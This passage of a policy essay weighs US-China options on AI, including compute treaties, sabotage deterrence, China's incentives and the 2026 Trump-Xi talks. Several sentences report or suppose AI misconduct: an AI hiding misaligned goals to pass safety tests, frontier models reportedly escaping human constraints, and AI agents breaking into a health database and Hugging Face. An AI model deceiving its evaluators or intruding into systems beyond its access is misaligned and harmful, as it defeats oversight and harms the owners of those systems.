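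*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence but also expects it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to attack them. The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than attack. An American president who expected them to think this way would have less reason to stop.

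Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that these dangers come from the race itself, because a state that thinks a rival is about to dominate it will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about it. That seems right, and it is also a problem for anyone who wants to win the race. But even if governments may be tempted to attack anyway, a public doctrine of sabotage could make an attack more likely. Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a sudden defeat, and he fears that mutual threats would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

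To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, open their projects to inspection and avoid hardening their data centres too much. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get verified agreements, because rivals will not accept a voluntary halt that nobody can enforce. Abecassis finds this partly circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten a project it can't see.

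Deterrence therefore avoids the critics' objections only in its most dangerous form. The safer form needs inspections and some agreement about what is forbidden, and critics of a treaty doubt that China would honour either. Abecassis would set the trigger for sabotage earlier, at chipmaking and large concentrations of compute, which foreign governments can observe much more easily. That would be close to a compute agreement with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

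### Preparing to survive the race

Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch Chinese progress closely, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, proposes a similar strategy. It is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it.

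Such a strategy requires very little of China, since better defences are useful even if Beijing breaks its promise not to attack. It also suits critics who expect AI to advance gradually. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will come in many steps and at different times in different fields, so no country will suddenly gain complete power over another. He expects a series of separate dangers, and in early 2026 he thought the first might come within months. The Hugging Face break-in that July fits his prediction. Amodei's later warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development is harder to reconcile with a gradual transition.

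Preparation could make a treaty harder to reach. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that it can survive a first strike. If both countries spent several years hiding their chips, they would find it very hard to agree on how many existed.

### Is any of this enough?

Supporters of a compute agreement answer that none of these measures stops a race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as a "floor" for judging other proposals, meaning that anyone who offers a smaller measure should be able to explain how AI development would turn out under it and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's.

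Kokotajlo argues that better safety practices would not be enough, for two reasons. First, a very capable AI might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until they could no longer stop it, so it could pass the tests that American and Chinese experts had shared. Second, safety takes time. He compares it to fitting a car with seat belts and airbags, which is not free, and he thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at full speed. Companies in a close race might therefore skip precautions even if they knew exactly which ones to take.

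His own domestic rule would help with the second problem, but only while the United States was willing to let China gain on it. Sabotage might also provide more time, but it would risk war. Preparation could limit the harm from hackers and terrorists, but it is much less likely to protect a country from a superintelligence that its own companies built and could not control.

This reply is convincing if superintelligence is only a few years away, but if it is decades away, governments have time to start with talks and add stronger measures as they learn more. Supporters are also comparing the small steps with a treaty that they themselves consider unlikely. A modest measure may do more good than a better one if it is the only one governments will adopt.

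Governments can combine these approaches. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* finds "some kernel of truth" in many of the rival plans, including deterrence and export controls. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and says that governments would then need to adapt quickly. They could do that much faster if they had already counted their own chips and developed the equipment to monitor them, neither of which requires the other country's consent.

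## Whether China has reason to accept limits

Unlike the smaller steps, a compute agreement would require China to accept a limit, so its prospects depend on what Chinese leaders want from AI and how much they fear it. The best public evidence is what officials and state media publish. Both have begun to write in strong terms about losing control of AI, but officials are also planning a large expansion of computing power and have not proposed a cap.

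### What official sources say about the danger

The starkest warning appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Qing added that no country could manage such risks alone. Supporters of a compute agreement start from much the same premises.

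Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). But Qing gives the subject one sentence in a long essay, and writes far more about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and poor countries' lack of access to AI. Some readers may also take the sentence as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. The editors evidently stand by it, because Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated it on the journal's website on November 27, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

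The state broadcaster has taken a similar line. In *中美AI “拐点”* ("A Turning Point for the US and China on AI"), Lu (2026) wrote in October that the threat from AI is comparable to that of nuclear weapons in several respects, and perhaps harder to deal with. Lu's examples include an American military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health database, and the Hugging Face break-in. All of these involved American systems, so a Chinese viewer could easily conclude that American companies are the ones that need restraining.

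Chinese officials may also fear American AI more than AI in general. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how they reacted to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. At first they suspected hype, or a pretext for keeping the model from China. Later they worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on a protocol for misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The same fear is a weaker reason to accept a cap on computing power, because China could also protect itself by building an equivalent model or by getting access to American defensive tools, which Triolo suggests Washington consider offering.

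On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is good evidence that Beijing is willing to regulate its own companies. But Beijing could loosen those rules whenever it liked, whereas a treaty would give Washington a say in any changes.

### What Beijing proposes to do

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls on countries to assess and test for AI risks. It also calls for faster construction of data centres and more computing power, especially for developing countries.

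The organisation has a founding agreement but is not yet operating. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month, among them Iran and Vietnam. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify it, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

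Sun and Zhou's (2026) report for China's state news agency, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, lists the priorities of the World AI Cooperation Organisation as training and technical help for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations. It adds that membership will not bring "unnecessary constraints or limits" on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves a little room for limits, but the organisation will not be an inspectorate, and countries are unlikely to agree a compute cap through a body that recruits members with this promise.

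Qing's recommendations are just as mild. Qing says governments should respect one another's choice of regulatory model, leave industry room to experiment, draw safety red lines and keep AI under human control. A limit on training runs could be one of these red lines, but Qing doesn't define any. Because rival blocs can't agree on much, Qing would have them start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. They would address the danger to human survival, which Qing warned about in the Party journal, only later.

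Qing also blames "individual countries", evidently meaning the United States, for repeated unilateral export controls, which have damaged trust and held up work on joint risk assessment and military AI. A Chinese negotiator could use the same argument to demand an end to export controls before any serious talks about safety.

### Building more compute

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. It calls for national computing hubs, cheaper compute for small firms, and exploring the construction of "ultra-large" clusters, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved the power bills of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. A cap on computing power would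 strand some of this investment, and the companies and provinces that made it would lobby against the cap.

The planners show much less interest in superintelligence. They encourage researchers to explore paths towards "general-purpose" AI, but the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for that year only, does not mention it. The writer Johanna Costigan infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Asia Times (2026) reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, sees China's advantage in its many factories and industries rather than in building the largest model.

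A government with these priorities would lose relatively little from a ban on giant training runs, as long as its factories could keep using existing AI. But it would see little reason to give up anything to prevent a superintelligence it doesn't expect soon. Chinese AI companies may be closer to the American view. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously and superintelligence much less so.

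#### The H200s that Beijing didn't want

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 shows how much it values independence. Washington was ready to license the chip, and China's leading AI companies wanted it because no domestic chip could replace it for some work. Chinese officials held up the purchases anyway. Lee traces the delay to a debate between "security hawks" and "development boosters" over whether American chips would deepen China's dependence. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says buying from Nvidia also means depending on Taiwan.

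China approved no purchases during Trump's visit in May 2026, according to *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, a Brookings Institution study (Hass, 2026). By early September, China had quietly let several large technology companies start buying limited quantities.

Chinese leaders were therefore willing to have less compute for a while so that they could make their own chips later. This weakens any plan to offer them American chips in exchange for accepting limits. It also seems to conflict with China's demand that Washington ease its export controls, which the columnist Chen Xia, quoted by Asia Times, counts among the issues China "truly cares about". Both positions make sense if Beijing mainly wants to prevent Washington from being able to cut off its chip supply. In that case, it would value chipmaking machines far more than finished chips, but American officials would be least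 willing to offer the machines.

### How Beijing reads American offers

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, thinks Chinese leaders are working out the lowest price they must pay for calm relations with Washington. They want time to become more self-reliant, and they don't expect a breakthrough with Trump. Hass gives several reasons for their caution:

- They think China's position is improving. They made Trump retreat in the 2025 trade war, and Chinese commentators now describe a "strategic stalemate" between equals.
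- They doubt that any improvement would last. Trump turned on China in early 2020, soon after praising a trade deal, and his successor in 2029 may be tougher.
- They may give more weight to American strategy documents than to Trump's compliments. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".
- Xi is busy at home with a weak economy, a vast anti-corruption campaign and a Party Congress due in autumn 2027. The campaign has also made officials afraid to show initiative.

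Doubt that a deal would last is the most serious of these for a compute agreement, because China would give up years of growth in exchange for a promise that later US presidents would have to keep. Xi's domestic distractions matter less, because in the Plan A scenario the two countries don't make their deal until 2029, after both the congress and the end of Trump's term. Hass is also describing the whole relationship, in which AI is one issue among many. An AI disaster could quickly change leaders' priorities.

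Chinese media were suspicious when the US government proposed AI talks in July 2026. Some commentators said the Americans wanted to talk because they feared they were losing. A writer for the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, argued that the US government no longer hoped to knock China out of the race and was trying to prolong America's lead. Chen expected "toothless" clauses on risk and thought the United States wanted global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. A cap that froze each country's compute at its present level would fit that description.

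### What a trailing country wants

Plan A's supporters think that China would accept an enforced tie because it is behind, while Dodge and Hochberg think it would sign to slow the United States down and then cheat. Hass's account suggests that Beijing may want to do neither.

| Reading | What Beijing would seek | What it would resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants a tie | Equal ceilings, with inspectors in American data centres | Terms that preserve the American lead |
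| It wants to slow the leader and cheat | A quick, loosely worded cap on the largest models | Declaring its chips and admitting inspectors |
| It wants time | Dialogue, crisis channels and an end to export controls | Any cap, at least for now |

The record so far fits the last reading best. A government with a "strong preference" for arms control that would hold back its rival ought to be asking for it, and China isn't. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed the whole plan, though it could have taken up the idea and tried to drop the parts it disliked, such as tighter chip controls. But the tie reading fits this evidence no better, because China hasn't asked to inspect American data centres either. Governments often hide what they would accept until a negotiation is under way, so neither reading is ruled out.

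The argument from weakness depends on how likely each country thinks it is to win the race. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country, a tie 0.5 and losing 0. The expected value of racing then equals the country's estimate of its chance of winning, so it should prefer a tie whenever that estimate is below 50%. If everyone agrees that China's chance is 20%, China wants the tie and the United States, at 80%, doesn't.

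But each government acts on its own estimate of its chances, and the two estimates need not add up to 100%. If Chinese leaders think they have a 60% chance of winning and American leaders think they have an 80% chance, both will refuse an agreement that amounts to a tie. Hass's evidence suggests that Beijing is roughly this confident. If so, supporters are wrong to infer that China would accept limits, even if it really is losing.

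Fear of a catastrophe can make a deal worthwhile for both countries, even if each still expects to win the race. If racing also carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, the race is worth 0.36 to China (0.6 × 0.6) and 0.48 to the United States (0.8 × 0.6), so both should now take the tie. This assumes that the tie is safe and that neither side cheats. If so, and if Chinese leaders believe the *Qiushi* warning, that warning matters more to the prospects of a deal than China's place in the race does.

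#### If China catches up

Chinese commentators already think the gap is closing. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that came fourth of 189 in one independent ranking. Zhou also writes that the main obstacle to expanding AI is now a shortage of electricity rather than chips. This shift would favour China, which added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in the five years to 2025. But Huawei's small output and Chinese companies' eagerness to buy H200s suggest that China is still short of chips.

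If China caught up with the United States, its leaders would have less to gain than American leaders from an agreement that kept the two countries even, the reverse of the position while China is behind. China would also depend less on imported chips, so threatening to cut them off would no longer put much pressure on it to keep a treaty. But the terms would be easier to write, because equal ceilings would no longer require the United States to give up a lot, and a freeze would no longer leave China behind.

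If China caught up, the critics' argument would also weaken, because China could no longer use a mutual pause to close the gap. It could still cheat to get ahead, but so could the United States. Chinese laboratories would begin to face the dangers of frontier AI themselves, whereas for now they can watch American companies encounter them first.

### Could Beijing enforce a limit at home?

Even if Chinese leaders signed an agreement and meant to keep it, they would still have to make companies and local officials obey. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. It assigns enforcement to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

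China has no regulators of that kind. The two main bodies that oversee AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to enforce rules in campaigns, when the Party makes an issue a priority, and unevenly at other times. Between campaigns, a company could train several models just under the legal threshold and merge them into a stronger one. Local officials might also help the company, because they win promotion by bringing growth and investment to their region and would not want to lose a laboratory or data centre.

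After Beijing launched a plan to clean up the air in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. They stopped only after the leadership found out that it was being deceived and cared enough to send its own inspectors, who bypassed the local governments entirely. Under an AI treaty, Beijing might not have as much time to discover and correct violations.

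There is a good case that one-party rule would make compliance faster. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina's forum that China's hierarchy can quickly align legislation, permits and local experiments once leaders decide an industry is strategic. Driverless taxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Her example is about speeding up a technology, but Beijing has also restrained its technology companies abruptly, without having to wait for a legislature or fight them in court.

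The H200 episode is better evidence, because it involved AI chips. Beijing kept some of its richest companies from buying H200s, which they badly wanted and Washington was willing to sell. It could probably make the same companies respect a cap. Smaller firms with smuggled chips would be harder to control.

Zhang also describes how Chinese regulators often let a new technology grow and step in once concrete harm appears, an approach the Five-Year Plan's drafters call "trigger-based regulation". This has worked tolerably for internet companies, but it would suit a compute agreement badly. The first unmistakable harm from superintelligence might be irreversible, so officials would have to enforce strict limits on laboratories that had not yet done anything wrong.

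Civil nuclear power offers a partial model. China's nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, but they are technically competent and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Similar arrangements for data centres would partly make up for the regulators' lack of independence. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian sites to open to the agency and keeps its military sites closed, and a secret AI project would most likely be in a military data centre.

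No regulator inside China could stop the leadership from approving such a project, so compliance would depend on what China's leaders wanted. Their record since the trade truce of October 2025 is mixed. Hass reports progress on fentanyl, where Beijing has put new export controls on the chemicals used to make it and has joined American police in investigations and arrests. On rare earths, whose export Beijing fully controls, American officials complain that China is "only partly meeting its obligations". China gives up little by restricting fentanyl chemicals, but rare earths are its best source of leverage over the United States, and compute matters to Beijing at least as much as rare earths do.

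## Whether Washington would accept limits, and what the talks have produced

A compute agreement needs the consent of both the United States and China. The plainest refusals during 2026 came from Washington, although critics mostly ask whether Beijing would cheat. By early December the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit or monitor computing power, and neither had publicly proposed doing so.

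### What four meetings produced

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, 2024 | Nothing of substance | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To open a government dialogue on AI | An understanding between the leaders, who signed nothing on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Written lists of outcomes from both governments |
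| Shenzhen, November 2026 | That AI needs some "joint guardrails" | A remark by Trump |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | That humans should take part in military decisions | A television interview with the US Treasury secretary |

#### Geneva and Beijing

The Biden administration held the first official AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. It sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China, according to Singer, sent foreign policy specialists to get export controls lifted. The talks made little progress, but neither delegation had come to negotiate a cap on compute, so this is weak evidence of how China would respond if offered one.

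Official talks on AI safety then lapsed for two years. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at China's Tsinghua University. They signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and predicted that later meetings would manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

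#### Washington

The United States and China held the first meeting of their AI dialogue in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during wider trade consultations.

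Just before the meeting, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the two countries should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, so that neither could use extreme risks as leverage. But the same officials were handling both subjects, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, so the problem that had stalled the Geneva talks remained.

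After the summit, each government published a list of outcomes. China's has eight items, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents. Nothing on the list deals with chips, data centres or the size of training runs.

The American text on AI is almost identical, except that it refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating about AI far beyond human experts. The White House said that China had agreed to use the new name too, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,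 but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government describes what both have accepted.

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, a quick explanation might have kept Beijing from treating it as an American attack. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report. In mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel worked perfectly, each government would learn about accidents only after they happened, and would not learn how many chips the other had or what it was training.

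CBS News reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because both have also declared AI vital to global competition.

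#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which Xi had already said in Washington. A government could accept that principle without limiting how many data centres it builds.

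The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone, for instance, to choose its own targets as long as a person had launched the operation.

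Both versions are Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed to. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it came from Biden and Xi themselves. Even if both countries kept the Shenzhen promise in its broadest form, either could train a model of any size.

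Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This was the only change to compute that week. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved when the meeting ended. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

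#### Did the dialogue meet on time?

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the White House said the next session of the dialogue would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and a week later the talks were still due. The leaders discussed AI within the month, so the governments might count that as the promised session. If officials also held a separate session, neither government appears to have publicised it.

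Bessent's speech on November 10 is the best guide to the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those subjects resemble the safety talks without bargaining that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

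### What Washington says it wants

The Trump administration opposed international restraint soon after taking office. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned them against working with authoritarian regimes on the technology. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The declaration did not cap compute, so China gave up very little by signing, but the United States would not endorse even general language.

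The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan tells officials to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. It leaves no obvious place for an agreement to restrict American data centres.

In September 2026, in the weeks around Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and at the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

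In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the same time he announced a voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, to address concerns about AI. The accord might improve the companies' behaviour, but it cannot replace an agreement with Beijing, because it places no duty on Chinese developers and the American companies can leave it if they feel that rivals are gaining on them.

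Dodge and Hochberg fear that the United States would keep a treaty while China broke it, but Trump objects mainly to giving up a lead and says American law is protection enough. Better inspections wouldn't address either of his points, so he might refuse a compute agreement even if he were certain that China would comply. To change his mind, supporters would have to convince him that the lead is worth less than he thinks, or that AI is much more dangerous than he thinks.

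Some of Trump's advisers have doubted the danger altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to slow down before it arrives. He also has less reason to deny China chips, which partly explains why American export policy has changed direction so often.

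Seven weeks after rejecting cooperation with China, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been polite after a friendly meeting. Until someone specifies the guardrails, supporters of an agreement can conclude only that his position isn't fixed.

### How companies promoted the race

Trump's language about winning has a history in the technology industry. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces how companies had made this argument in Washington for years, often while asking for money or lighter regulation:

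- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI means human-level AI) and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
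- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

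Companies have also put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that, in its view, help China gain superiority.

The race argument could still be right even if companies profit from making it. American officials also had their own reasons to worry, beginning with China's 2017 announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But companies have used the argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Believing that the United States is in a race therefore doesn't settle what it should do, and officials who hear the argument from a company should consider that company's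 commercial interests.

Transformer also reports that people worried about catastrophic risk from AI helped to build Washington's case for racing. Several of them shaped Biden's export controls, on the theory that the first country to reach human-level AI might dominate permanently. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded research centres and congressional fellowships that influenced the policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

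By September 2026, however, the largest developers were asking governments for shared rules. Amodei and Altman made that request to the UN Security Council, telling it that AI had become a threat to global security. Altman also wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

The change weakens the claim that industry is now the main obstacle to limits, although not every company agrees with Amodei and Altman. The two may also be serving their own interests, since Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing and verification rules they favour. Thorbecke suspects that even the companies that cite China feel the most pressure from one another, which an agreement with Beijing would relieve only if it restrained American companies equally.

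### A freeze on data centres, and a split on the right

The proposal in Congress that comes closest to a limit on compute, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, does not depend on China's consent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, which would indefinitely freeze data centres above 20 megawatts. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 20,000 H100s, at roughly 1,000 watts a chip. Running at full speed, those chips would need roughly five to ten months to perform the computation for training Grok 4, depending on the numerical precision used.

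The act would therefore limit AI development only loosely. Companies could keep training on the very large sites they already own, and might link several new ones that are each just below the limit. But because the act would apply only in the United States, it is open to the argument against slowing down alone, which does not apply to a treaty.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in the conservative magazine Washington Examiner that a moratorium "pauses American AI" rather than AI as a whole (*America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, 2026). He notes that Chinese state media warn Americans about the electricity that data centres use, while local governments in China cut power bills for data centres there. China's installed generating capacity grew by 15.5% in the year to March 2026, and its data-centre capacity may nearly double to 60 gigawatts by 2030.

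Leamer is right that Beijing would welcome a freeze that applied only to America. But he overstates what China would gain, because he assumes that China will build every megawatt that Americans don't. Data centres also need chips, and Huawei makes few of them, while Washington restricts what Nvidia can sell to China. A developer that cancels a site in Virginia is more likely to build in another American state or an allied country than in China. Over several years, however, a freeze would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

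The Chinese propaganda doesn't show that American opposition is a foreign project. Leamer cites a count of 142 activist groups in 24 states and $64 billion of data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed over two years. That resistance is substantial, but people who object to a data centre near their homes don't necessarily want an agreement with China to limit computing power.

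Before Xi's visit, the same magazine published the opposite advice in *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner article that urges Trump to use his skill as a dealmaker to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi. It argues that reckless competition is making people more likely to lose control of AI, and that Xi has recently shown interest in cooperating on AI governance. Leamer, by contrast, sees the existential threat as an authoritarian government that outbuilds America, and considers warnings about AI itself a distraction from that threat.

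The two essays show that a Republican can present a treaty as a victory for Trump, which may matter more than a technical case for verification, but they can't show how many conservatives hold either view. A Democratic proposal for a freeze doesn't give Trump the same chance to claim a victory. The official record up to December is much closer to Leamer's position, though neither the September dialogue nor the November remark about guardrails fully fits it.

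### Which government is refusing?

Two and a half years of intermittent talks have so far produced no limit on compute, as critics predicted. The talks did not test the critics' explanation, which is that China would refuse a limit or cheat on one. Most of the refusals on record came from the United States, which has made no public offer for China to refuse, and there is no agreement for China to break.

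China might not have accepted a cap. Beijing has asked for looser chip controls but not for a cap, and nothing it said at the summits would restrict its own construction. Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI where it is may be accurate, though he is not a neutral witness. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down, and the evidence supports them.

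American reluctance is probably the bigger obstacle at present. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it would give up more under equal limits, and its president says openly that he wants to stay ahead. Kokotajlo had guessed that Washington was less likely than Beijing to want a deal. Chinese leaders have been vaguer, which leaves them more room to either accept an offer or avoid one.

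Amodei's suggestion to the Security Council would be one way to test whether the two governments would accept inspections. Governments would start with a promise that all of them could accept, such as not using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify one another's commitments. If China rejected inspections that the United States had accepted, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now, but if Washington rejected them first, nobody would learn what China would have done.

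### Does pessimism make a deal less likely?

Transformer quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article warns that this story could become self-fulfilling. Whether it could depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. With the payoffs in the earlier two-country example and a 40% risk of catastrophe, a country should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. If a year of confident predictions about Chinese cheating lowered American officials' estimate of that chance from 55% to 45%, they would switch from holding back to racing, even though nothing in China had changed.

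At a 10% risk, predictions about the rival make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Trump seems closer to this case. He talks about winning far more than about Chinese cheating, so greater optimism about Beijing probably wouldn't persuade him to accept limits. Pessimism about Beijing could do more harm under a later president who feared AI and was undecided about China.

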